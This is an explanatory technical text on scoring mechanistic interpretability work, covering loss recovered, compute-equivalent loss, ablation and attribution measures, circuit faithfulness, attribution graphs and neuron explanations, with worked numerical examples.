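In the simplest test, the reconstruction x̂ takes the place of x at every token, and the later layers continue from there. The raw result is a rise in next-token loss, which many researchers convert into a percentage called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_removed − L_replaced) / (L_removed − L_original)

L_original is the loss of the intact model, L_replaced is the loss with the reconstruction, and L_removed is the loss with the layer's activations removed. A replacement that leaves the loss unchanged scores 100%, one that raises it as much as removal does scores 0%, and one that raises it more scores below zero.

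The result depends on how the researchers remove the activations. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 3.0, and replacing one feed-forward layer's activations with a dictionary's reconstruction of them raises the loss to 3.3.

| Removal by | L_removed | Damage from removal | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 12.0 | 9.0 | 97% |
| Mean values | 4.0 | 1.0 | 70% |

The dictionary and the damage it does are the same in both rows. The dictionary looks better when compared with zeros because zeros do more than delete information. A layer may add nearly the same large vector to the residual stream at every token, and later layers can depend on that vector even though it has nothing to do with the text. Zeros remove this vector too, so the later layers receive inputs unlike any in training. A model that gave each of 50,000 tokens the same probability would have a loss of 10.8, so the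 model with zeros, at 12.0, does worse than uniform guessing. Replacing activations with their mean keeps the constant part and deletes only what varies between tokens.

Replacing activations with zeros is especially harmful in the residual stream, which contains everything the earlier layers have computed. Gao and colleagues warn that the harm is so great that even a very poor account of the model's behavior can recover a high percentage of the loss. Their 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4 recovers 98.2% of the loss relative to zeros, a figure they give only for completeness.

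Percentages from different places in a model are also hard to compare. Lieberum and colleagues note that replacing the residual stream with its mean raises the loss far more than doing the same to a single attention or feed-forward layer. Suppose removal raises the loss by 9.0 in the residual stream and by 0.1 at one feed-forward layer, while using the dictionaries for those two places raises it by 0.3 and 0.03. The residual-stream dictionary then recovers 97% and the feed-forward one 70%, although the residual-stream dictionary raises the loss ten times as much. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues chose the rise in loss itself as their main measure, which needs no removal baseline.

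Loss recovered is still commonly used. *Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports it for dictionaries divided into several smaller networks. A change to the encoder lowered the squared reconstruction error of one such dictionary by 10.9% on average but improved loss recovered by only 1.75%. The error it removed may have hardly affected the model's predictions, or loss recovered may already have been so close to its maximum that it had little room to rise. Readers need the underlying losses to tell whether the improvement was useful.

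If a report states the losses and the baseline, a good result supports the claim that the dictionary preserves most of what this layer contributes to average next-token prediction on the tested texts. Variance explained can't show this, because how much an error affects prediction depends on the model's later layers.

### Converting the loss into training compute

Gao and colleagues prefer another scale: the training compute a language model would need to reach the same loss as the model with the dictionary in it. For their GPT-4 dictionary, this is 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same measured loss is 98.2% on the earlier scale.

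The conversion uses a scaling curve, which relates a model's loss to the compute C spent on training it. In its simplest form, with constants A and α,

L(C) = A × C^(−α)

and the equivalent share of compute is

C_equivalent / C_original = (L_original / L_replaced)^(1/α)

With the example's losses of 3.0 and 3.3, and an α of 0.05 chosen for illustration, the share is (3.0/3.3)^20, or about 15%. A 10% rise in loss is therefore equivalent to an 85% cut in compute.

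The gap looks so much larger because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. With an α of 0.05, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by only 11%. Developers therefore use most of their training compute to lower the loss by the last few percent, and a dictionary that raises it by the same amount cancels that benefit.

The result is sensitive to the curve. An α of 0.1 would give 39% instead of 15%. If the curve also had a floor of 1.5 that no amount of compute could get below, the calculation would use the amounts by which the two losses exceed the floor, 1.5 and 1.8, and the share would be 16%. OpenAI could fit such a curve for GPT-4 because it had trained a series of smaller models in the same way. Outsiders often lack the data to do this. For example, EleutherAI wanted to judge a Gemma 2 9B dictionary by this measure but had no access to the model's loss curves.

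The "10% of the compute" figure also compares models only by their loss. GPT-4 with a dictionary inside could have the same loss as a model trained with a tenth of the compute but get very different results on a given task. The model trained with less compute never learned some of what GPT-4 learned. GPT-4 with the dictionary may retain that knowledge and lose accuracy because the reconstruction adds noise to every prediction. EleutherAI suggests a more direct check, running ordinary benchmarks on the model with the dictionary in place.

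### How high the percentage has to be

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023) is a written dialogue between Neel Nanda and two researchers from Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris. One of their main disputes was whether explaining a large share of a model's performance is a good sign. Greenblatt and Shlegeris argued that most of a language model's improvement over a trivial baseline comes from easy things, such as grammar and common phrases. On a scale that starts at mean values, GPT-2 small is most of the way to GPT-4.

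Suppose a model that predicts words only from how common they are has a loss of 7.0, a small old model has 3.0, and a large new one has 2.0. The small model achieves (7.0 − 3.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 80% of the large model's improvement over the word-frequency model. An explanation of the large model that captured only what the small one can do would therefore score 80%, but would leave out every ability that makes the large model more capable or more dangerous.

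They roughly estimate that explaining less than 98% of GPT-4's performance on web text, relative to a baseline of word or word-pair frequencies, would mean only matching GPT-3.5. They therefore set the threshold for large models at about 99%. Greenblatt and Shlegeris also wanted to place the loss on a compute curve.

Nanda called the comparison with GPT-3.5 compelling but thought 99% was too strict. He argued mainly that much of the difference that matters for safety probably comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, rather than from GPT-4 being slightly better everywhere. An explanation could cover those places and still have a modest overall percentage.

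Nanda also suspected that part of the lost performance comes from side effects of the replacement that are unrelated to the explanation. Substituted values can change the scale later layers use to normalize their inputs, or upset a balance in which one attention head partly cancels another. His opponents saw little reason to assume this when the explanation could simply be wrong. They were open in principle to retraining the rest of the model around the replacement, which would correct such side effects. But the retrained layers might also learn to compute what the explanation leaves out, and the recovered performance would then be wrongly credited to the explanation.

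The disagreement was partly about real cases. Nanda's best example was an attention head in GPT-2 small that stops the model from repeating earlier words. An explanation based on this behavior recovered 77% of the head's effect on the loss over ordinary text, and a more specific version recovered 30 to 40%. Nanda saw this as a sign of progress, but the other side did not consider 30 to 40% a complete explanation.

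They also discussed induction heads, which complete repeated sequences. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text, a new "A" leads to the prediction "B". The induction hypothesis might explain less than 1% of what is going on in such a head by the sceptics' preferred measure. They expected that replacing the head with code that does strict induction would recover 10 to 20% when compared with mean values.

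Greenblatt and Shlegeris make a better argument than Nanda about what a percentage can establish. Nanda may be right that the important differences are in a few places, but an average loss isn't enough to confirm that an explanation covers them. The average rises by the same amount whether a replacement raises the loss on every token by 0.01 or on only one token in a thousand by 10.

A fairer test would use tasks on which the stronger model is much better. One example in the dialogue is interview-level problems from the programming benchmark APPS, where GPT-4 solves about 50% and GPT-3.5 about 20%. A version of GPT-4 that ran on its explained parts and still solved 40% would preserve two thirds of the gap. Greenblatt expected this to be about as hard as reaching 98% on web text, because solving such problems uses so much of the model.

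### Predictions from the explanations

None of these measures uses the written explanations. Ablation scoring does: it is the test in which Bills and colleagues replaced a single neuron's activations with the judge's predictions. According to Atkinson and Feucht, it measures the change in the model's output as a Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. For two sets of next-token probabilities P and Q, with M halfway between them,

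KL(P‖M) = Σ P(t) × ln(P(t) / M(t))

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where the sum runs over all tokens t. JS is 0 if P and Q are identical and 0.69 if they share no possible token.

Suppose only two next tokens are possible, and the intact model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. It gives 0.8 and 0.2 with the predicted activations, and 0.5 and 0.5 with the neuron fixed at its mean value. The divergence from the original output is 0.010 with the predictions and 0.102 with the mean, so using the predictions instead of the mean reduces the divergence by about 90%.

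This test is stricter than the simulation score in one respect, because the predicted values must have the right scale as well as the right pattern. It also gives more weight to errors that change the output. But it covers only the chosen texts, and Bills and colleagues warn that even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on unusual texts, because they describe a correlation and not the mechanism behind it. The test also replaces only one of the model's 307,200 neurons.

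Gao and colleagues replaced the features of a whole layer at once. Language-model judges were too expensive for this, so they used a program that turns activating texts into patterns of words. For each text it finds the shortest ending that still produces at least half of the feature's original activation, then checks which words it can exchange for a wildcard. The result is an explanation in the form of short phrases with gaps. They multiplied the predicted values s by a constant that brings them as close as possible to the true activations a:

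c = E[s × a] / E[s²]

The dictionary then turned the rescaled predictions back into activations for layer 8 of GPT-2 small.

An overly broad explanation does harm here, even if it looks perfect on the usual tests, because it lowers the constant c. Suppose a pattern predicts a value of 1 at ten tokens, and the feature has an activation of 5 at four of them and 0 at the other six. Then c is 20/10, or 2, so the model receives 2 at all ten tokens instead of 5 at four and 0 at six. If the pattern covered only the four correct tokens, c would be 5 and the replacement would be exact.

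With these replacements, Gao and colleagues could account for more of GPT-2 small than they could by explaining only bigrams, the tendency of one word to follow another. Larger dictionaries with fewer active features per token did better. Bigrams are a weak baseline for a language model, but the explanations were limited to word patterns, which can't describe something like "sarcasm" or "a claim the speaker doubts".

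EleutherAI tried to run a layer of a model using written explanations of its features. In preliminary experiments, a language model that read the explanations replaced a dictionary's encoder, and this almost completely destroyed the subject model's performance. To find out why, the team divided the task into three parts: recognizing the active features, recognizing the inactive ones, and predicting how strong the active ones are.

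The experiment used a dictionary for layer 11 of Gemma 2 9B. The dictionary has about 131,000 features, and around 50 are active at any given token. Llama 3.1 8B, the usual judge, read an explanation and a 32-token text, then predicted whether the feature was active at the last token. It did this for every active feature and 1,000 random inactive ones for each text.

| What the judge used | Active features recognized |
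|---|---|
| Explanations from the strongest texts | 34% |
| The same, after fine-tuning the judge | 28% |
| Explanations from weak and strong texts | 42% |
| The same, with a 70-billion-parameter judge | 44% |
| The same, with each explanation's detection score | 57% |
| The same, with each explanation's fuzzing score | 58% |

The last two rows use the 8-billion-parameter judge. Giving it each explanation's score helped more than using a much larger model, so the scores contain useful information about individual features. But even the best result misses four in ten.

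Missing some active features does not always ruin the model's output. When the team kept only the most active fifth of the features and gave them their true values, the KL divergence from the original output was within an order of magnitude of the divergence with the full dictionary. When they chose features at random, they needed most of them to get that close. It helps that the judge recognized strong activity more easily than weak activity. But when it missed some of the strongest features, the divergence could exceed 10. If the intact model were certain of the next token, a divergence of 10 would mean that the altered model gave that token a probability of about one in 22,000.

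Inactive features cause a worse problem because there are so many of them. The judge correctly rejected about 90%, but with 131,000 features, the remaining 10% come to about 13,000 false alarms at every token, compared with 21 of the 50 active features correctly recognized. The balanced accuracy would still be (0.42 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.66, an ordinary detection score. EleutherAI estimates that the judge would have to reject at least 99.9% of inactive features for the text to be coherent, which would still leave about 130 false alarms.

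Requiring more confidence from the judge did not solve this. At a cutoff of 50%, it marked about 9,000 features as active, including 40% of the truly active ones. When the team accepted only answers with more than 99.9% confidence, about 170 features remained, and a truly active feature was among them only 1% of the time.

Predictions of activation strength were also poor. For features known to be active, the correlation between predicted and real activation was only 0.16 to 0.21. EleutherAI also measured its results against the model with the dictionary in place, so they don't include any damage from the dictionary itself. For example, if a dictionary recovers 70% of the loss, and predictions from explanations recover half of what the dictionary does, the explanations recover 35%.

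### Strong activations in Qwen's neurons

Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire avoid the dictionary and its error by working directly with neurons. Their November 2026 study uses Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

At every token, the team kept the most strongly activated neurons and set the weakest 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. The selection changes from token to token, and a neuron that is weak on one token may be essential on the next, so this result does not mean that the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons. The removed activations are also not negligible, because on the illustrative scaling curve with an α of 0.05 and no floor, a model trained with 56% of the compute would have the same 2.9% higher loss.

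The share also leaves out some neurons. According to inneratom-ai, Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts but did not touch the shared expert, which processes every token. If the shared expert is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. That fits a shared expert with 512 neurons, since (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) is 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss. The model still relies mostly on strong activations, but the 92.2% figure overstates the contrast with weak ones.

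Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents run experiments on the neurons and write descriptions of them. A judge given a neuron's description could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, a model used the descriptions to write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something that drives the neurons, because a description of an accidental pattern would be unlikely to produce activations that strong.

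The 95% is harder to interpret. Random text contains few near misses, and in ordinary use most passages don't activate a given neuron. If one passage in 100 does, and the judge correctly classifies 95% of the passages that activate the neuron and 95% of those that don't, only 16% of the passages it selects will activate the neuron.

The substitution test comes closest to joining explanations and behavior. The team removed a neuron's activations, put back values that a judge had predicted token by token from the description, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. In the strong ranges, the predictions recovered 73% of the damage that could be restored:

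share recovered = (D_removed − D_predicted) / (D_removed − D_ceiling)

D is the damage to the model's predictions in each case, and the ceiling is the best result that counts as achievable. If removing a neuron does 1.0 units of damage and the ceiling leaves 0.4, then 0.6 can be repaired. Recovering 73% of that repairs 0.44 units, or 44% of all the damage. If the ceiling left no damage, recovering 73% would repair 0.73 units. Working out how much of a neuron's effect its description accounts for therefore requires both the percentage and the ceiling.

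The strong ranges are activations above the neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd, roughly 6% of all its values. Tigges and colleagues concentrate on them because these activations have most of the influence on later layers. But the restriction leaves out the other 94%, whose individual effects are small but add up. It also makes the task easier, because a judge that works only where the neuron is strongly active can't raise false alarms elsewhere. This matters for running a model on descriptions, since false alarms were the largest obstacle in EleutherAI's experiments.

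Some of the neurons' apparent simplicity may also come from the router. inneratom-ai found that neurons in experts look unusually selective when one counts only the tokens the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. If the router does much of the sorting, a neuron's description only partly explains when it fires. inneratom-ai has not repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on which token is being processed, so the effect there could be smaller.

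The study supports the claim that when a typical neuron in this model fires strongly, its description predicts the strength well enough to repair much of the damage from removing the neuron. This is a clear advance on the explanations of 2023. The result isn't directly comparable with EleutherAI's failure, because Tigges and colleagues replaced one neuron at a time and left the rest of the model intact.

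### Many layers at once

Good results for single layers don't guarantee a good result for the whole model. Each dictionary learns from the activations of the intact model. If other dictionaries replace the earlier layers, its inputs will contain their errors and may be unlike anything in its training data. Another problem is that later layers can sometimes correct a small error in one layer, but not if researchers have replaced those layers too.

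A simple calculation shows how much depends on what later layers do with an error. Suppose each of 17 layers adds one unit of error and multiplies what it receives by g:

e_new = g × e_old + 1

If each of 17 replaced layers adds one unit of error and multiplies the error it receives by g, the total is 17 units when g is 1, 4.9 when g is 0.8, and 40.5 when g is 1.1. Tests on single layers don't determine g for the fully replaced model, so finding the total error requires running that model.

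Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, did this at Anthropic with an 18-layer language model. They used transcoders, which resemble dictionaries but predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the same activations. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

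ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) × a_ℓ′, summed over layers ℓ′ up to ℓ

Here a_ℓ′ holds the feature activations at layer ℓ′, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted output of the feed-forward part at layer ℓ. The model has no feed-forward part in its first layer, so the transcoder replaces the feed-forward parts in the other 17. Only around a hundred features are active at each token.

With 10 million features, the largest version they trained for this model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. Agreement rose with the number of features, and the cross-layer version did better than separate transcoders for each layer. If errors at the 17 layers were independent and any one of them prevented a match, 96% agreement at each layer would produce about 50% overall, so reporting only the per-layer figures would make the replacement seem much closer to the original than it is.

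The 50% agreement figure depends on the choice of test cases. Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude uninteresting ones. Agreement on ordinary text is probably higher, because it takes a larger error to change the top token when the original model is confident. But agreement only requires both models to have the same top token. If the original gives that token a probability of 0.7 and the replacement gives it 0.3, they still agree as long as the replacement gives every other token less than 0.3.

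The replacement model still runs the original attention layers normally, and these determine which earlier tokens it uses. Its features also take values computed from their inputs, not values that a judge predicted from explanations. The 50% therefore estimates how well sparse features can replace the feed-forward layers. A version that ran on written explanations would have to overcome EleutherAI's difficulties at all 17 layers.

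For individual prompts, Ameisen and colleagues use a different version that adds the missing error back at every layer and fixes the attention patterns at their original values. They built this version to match the original model's output exactly on the given prompt, so the match is not evidence about the features. Their attribution graphs, which trace how features lead to one output, are based on this version.

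A later project replaces the attention layers as well. nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, uses three kinds of transcoder at every layer of GPT-2: one for the feed-forward part, one for the information that attention moves between tokens, and one for the attention pattern, which determines where that information comes from. The transcoder for the pattern learns separate features for queries, which represent what a token is looking for, and keys, which represent what earlier tokens offer. About 10 to 20 are active per token. Their product gives the score for token t attending to token s:

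Ŝ(t, s) = q̂_t · k̂_s / 8

Because the score is a product, errors in the two reconstructions combine. If both have the right direction but are 10% too short, every score shrinks to 81% of its true value. If a head attends to two tokens with true scores of 5 and 3, the higher-scoring token would then get 83% of the attention instead of 88%. That is a small change for one head, but GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and in a full replacement, errors in the earlier ones alter the input to the later ones.

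## Weighting components by their part in one behavior

Next-token loss is an average over every kind of text, but developers often want to know how well people understand one behavior, such as refusing a request for malware. For that, each component's weight has to come from a single output of the model. A common choice is the difference between two logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. For "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the output could be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

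### Attribution and ablation effect

There are two usual ways to measure how much a component with activation a contributes to an output y:

ablation effect = y(a) − y(0),  attribution = a × ∂y/∂a

The ablation effect is the change in the output y when researchers switch the component off. Attribution estimates this effect by multiplying the component's activation a by the gradient, the rate at which y responds to a small change in a. The estimate assumes that this rate stays the same as a falls to zero. Attribution takes much less compute, because one backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all components, whereas ablation needs a new run for each one. The estimate fails when y has stopped responding to small changes in a. For example, if y is the smaller of a and 1, and a is 3, the attribution is 0, but switching the component off lowers y from 1 to 0.

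The two measures can also disagree when one component is a backup for another. Suppose A has an activation of 3, and B's activation is 2 minus A's, or 0 if that is negative. The output is the sum of the two activations, which is 3, all of it from A. Removing A raises B's activation to 2, so the output falls only to 2. Removing B doesn't change the output, and removing both reduces it to 0.

| Measure | A | B | Sum |
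|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Ablation, one at a time | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ablation, averaged over both orders of removal | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Ablating one component at a time accounts for only a third of the joint effect. The last row shows the effect of removing each component, averaged over both orders (A then B, and B then A). These averages, known as Shapley values, always add up to the joint effect, but ten components can be removed in 3.6 million different orders, so researchers have to use a sample of the orders.

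Which row to use depends on the claim. B did nothing on this prompt, so its attribution of 0 is right for a claim about what produced the output. A developer who plans to remove A needs to know about B, but B has no weight in either of the first two rows.

### Faithfulness and completeness of a circuit

Researchers often want a list of the components responsible for a behavior rather than a weight for each one. A circuit is such a list, sometimes with the connections between components. To test its faithfulness, they ablate everything outside the circuit and compare the output with that of the intact model:

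faithfulness = (logit difference of the circuit / logit difference of the full model) × 100%

Completeness is a stricter requirement: switching off any group of components in the circuit should have the same effect in the circuit as in the full model. In the backup example, a circuit that contains only A is 100% faithful, since its output is 3 with B ablated. But it is incomplete, because removing A leaves an output of 0 in the circuit and 2 in the model. The entire network passes both tests trivially, so a circuit must also be small to be useful.

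The best-studied example is a circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for sentences like the one about John and Mary. They tested it by replacing the activations outside the circuit with averages over similar sentences that contain three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These averages keep the information that a name should come next but remove which name it is. The circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference.

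In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated this test with small changes, each of which a careful researcher might have made.

| Change to the test | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole components | Higher |
| Insert activations from single sentences instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position, not just those outside the circuit's description | Lower |
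| Average over a larger set of sentences | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

Some combinations gave results above 100% or below 0%. The most worrying one ablated individual connections at specific token positions, which matches the original hypothesis best. Its median was well over 100%, meaning the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the whole model's did.

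To illustrate the last row of the table, suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Averaging the percentages for each prompt gives (75% + 200%)/2, or 138%. When the full model barely prefers either name, the percentage for that prompt can become enormous, and Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The percentages for the middle half of the prompts also spanned up to 50 points, so a circuit can match the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend looking at the worst cases as well as the average.

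An experiment with a tiny compiled model shows why it is difficult for researchers to agree on one correct ablation. Researchers had built the model from a known program, so its algorithm was certain. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Inserting that connection's activation from another input changes nothing, so the connection does not belong to the circuit under that ablation. It does belong when the ablation replaces the activation with zeros, because this destroys the position information. Both answers are correct, because the ablation helps to define the task. Three automated methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly when Miller and colleagues compared their results with the version for the right kind of ablation.

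Faithfulness tests whether the listed components are enough, but not whether an account of what they do is correct. Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests the account as well. The researcher first states what information each component uses, which determines which inputs should be interchangeable for it. For example, if an attention head in GPT-2 uses only the position of the repeated name, its activation on "When John and Mary … John" should be replaceable with its activation on "When Anna and Tom … Anna". The researcher makes such swaps throughout the model and checks whether the behavior persists. In the full version, every path from input to output gets its own swap, and the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. Even if each part counts as a single step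 that a path can pass through or skip, there are 2²⁴ paths, about 17 million. Because these experiments are often impractical, Miller and colleagues left them out of their study.

### Circuits of different sizes

A faithfulness score also depends on the size of the circuit, which the researcher usually sets. For this reason, *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, scores circuits at many sizes. Suppose a method's circuits reach a faithfulness of 40%, 90% and 130% when they keep 1%, 10% and 50% of a model's connections. The average faithfulness is 87%, partly because the largest circuit scores above 100%. The average distance from 100% is (60 + 10 + 30)/3, or 33 points, which counts the largest circuit's excess as an error. The average faithfulness is the better summary for someone who wants a circuit that performs the task well, while the average distance is better for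 someone who wants a circuit that behaves like the model.

*MIB* (2025) reports that its comparisons confirm the value of attribution methods but cast doubt on using sparse autoencoders to find variables that researchers already know the model computes.

A small circuit can be faithful only if the model uses few components for the task. *Sparse or Dense?* (2026) calls sparsity a prerequisite for circuit analysis, and researchers have to measure whether a model's computation is sparse. If 10,000 components each contribute a hundredth of a percent of an output, a circuit of 100 of them recovers about 1% of it, even if every attribution and explanation is perfect.

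### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues compute weights separately for every prompt. They use the corrected version of their replacement model, which adds the errors back and holds them and the attention patterns constant. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model, so activation times gradient gives each contribution exactly.

The resulting graph has four kinds of nodes: the tokens of the prompt, the features active at each position, the reconstruction errors, and the likely next tokens. The edge from feature s to feature t has weight a_s × w_st, where a_s is the activation of s and w_st is the gradient of t's input with respect to a_s. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the features can't explain what caused an error.

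One prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features for outputting D, A and G in the right positions, and these lead to a feature for outputting "DAG".

To find how much each node matters, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the incoming edges of each node so that they add up to 1. If M is the table of these scaled edges, the influence of every node on every other one is

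M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

where M covers direct edges, M² paths of two edges, and so on. Absolute values are a deliberate choice. If one feature contributes +5 to an output and another −4, their signed shares would be 500% and −400%, while absolute values give 56% and 44%. The drawback is that a feature that works against the output counts as much as one that supports it.

Two scores measure how far the features, rather than the errors, account for the output. Suppose the output receives 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error, and the feature receives 75% from a token and 25% from another error. The replacement score is the share of all path strength that runs from tokens to the output without meeting an error, which is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. The completeness score gives partial credit by averaging the share of each node's input that doesn't come from errors, weighted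 by the node's influence. If the output has a weight of 1 and the feature has a weight of 0.8, the completeness score is (1 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.75) / 1.8 = 0.78.

For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues give these values:

| Replacement model, 10 million features | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

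The completeness scores are almost equal, so most of the gap in the replacement scores probably comes from the difference in path length. On another example prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer version and 3.7 with separate transcoders. If a path survives each step with a probability equal to the completeness score, the replacement scores should be about 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, close to the values in the table.

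Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may not match the original model's computation. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from separate transcoders contains a chain of seven Copenhagen features that strengthen one another. The cross-layer version compresses the whole chain into features at the first layer. If the model builds up the signal step by step, the cross-layer graph describes it less accurately, despite its better score.

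Scores also fall when researchers prune a graph to make it readable. On another acronym prompt, completeness was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes, 0.70 for one with 55, and 0.58 for one with 27. Researchers therefore need to report the number of nodes with a completeness score.

High scores show that features carry most of the influence in the graph, but the graph describes the corrected replacement model, and the original model might work differently. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by changing features in the original. For pairs of features, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the later feature of switching off the earlier one. When they made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more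 reliable for effects between nearby layers than for long chains of effects.

Their addition example shows that a successful check can still be rough. For 36 + 59, one set of features tracks the last digits and another tracks the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the answer was 91.

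On some prompts, the graphs leave out the steps that explain the behavior. When Haiku was asked to choose the year World War II ended from three options, it answered B, and the graph traced this to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depends on attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many such cases their graphs are essentially useless. The graphs also omit features that are inactive because they were suppressed. For example, when Haiku recognizes a name, features for known entities switch off others that would lead it to say it can't answer. Those suppressed features get no weight, although the answer depends on their being off.

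Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since jointly replicated and extended the method. Circuits can also be made of ordinary neurons instead of learned features. In one such circuit, small groups of neurons handle the step from a city to its state, and changing their activations changes the model's answer.

### What a neuron adds to the output

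Looking at a component's effect can also change how many functions it appears to have. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", though an auditor who read only the activating texts might well count two unrelated functions. The neuron's automated description, from the pipeline of Choi and colleagues, doesn't mention John, so even if it had an excellent explanation score, it would leave out what the neuron contributes to either answer.

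In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project of Anthropic's fellows program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) find that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. Some of this simplicity follows from the architecture. Any number of patterns can make a neuron fire, but it can only add one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, or subtract it if the activation is negative. The architecture still allows that vector to contain several unrelated concepts, so the finding is informative.

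The 1% isn't directly comparable with the figures from Cammarata's audit. He counted neuron poles, mostly by what activates them, while Shone and Dunlap counted cases by what the neuron adds. A neuron with a dozen unrelated triggers and a single output could fail his audit and pass theirs. Both counts require judgment, since someone has to decide whether "John" the tool and "John" the apostle are one concept.

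The figure also depends on how well researchers can read a vector. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, which translates vectors inside the model into concepts by averaging gradients over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that the J-lens weights every position equally, so a few very noisy ones can corrupt the average. Their improved version sorts activations into clusters, fits a lens to each, and learns to discard the bad ones. A noisy lens might miss a second concept or show one that isn't there, so it would be useful to repeat the count with the newer version.

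Tigges and colleagues take a position between the two ways of counting. They trace which earlier components drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then group its activity by causal role into "modes". Most neurons have only one mode, or one that matters far more than the rest. One neuron they describe has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. If we weight each mode by its effect on ordinary text, this neuron has almost exactly one role. But on a prompt about a tornado, the rare mode may account for everything the neuron does.

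Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This is the backup problem on a larger scale, so researchers have to measure the neurons' combined effect.

### One number for one behavior

Explanation scores can be combined into a weighted mean, with each node weighted by its influence on the chosen output. Error nodes should stay in the mean with a score of 0, because nobody has explained them. Tokens can be left out, since they need no explanation. Detection scores need rescaling to 2 × BA − 1, so that a judge who guesses gets 0 instead of 0.5.

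In this invented example for one prompt, the influence of all features and errors has been scaled to add up to 100%:

| Nodes | Share of influence | Detection score | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features for words in the prompt | 40% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Features that promote the answer | 25% | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Other features | 15% | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Errors | 20% | none | 0 |

The combined score is 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.60. A developer who left out the errors and didn't rescale the scores would get 0.87 from the same data.

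The scaling matters because influence counts every step of a path. In the small graph with one feature and two errors, the feature has an influence of 0.8 and each error has 0.2, which adds up to 1.2 even before counting the token. A combined score of 0.60 is therefore an average over the steps of the computation, and it would be wrong to report it as "60% of the behavior explained".

Measuring effects to set the weights is worth the effort because it is often impossible to tell from explanations alone which components matter. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread collected ten groups of three to five features whose standard descriptions looked alike. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when they reversed its activation. One group, for the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", had three features that all seemed to be about blue. A plain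 average would count all three equally, although only one changed the answer.

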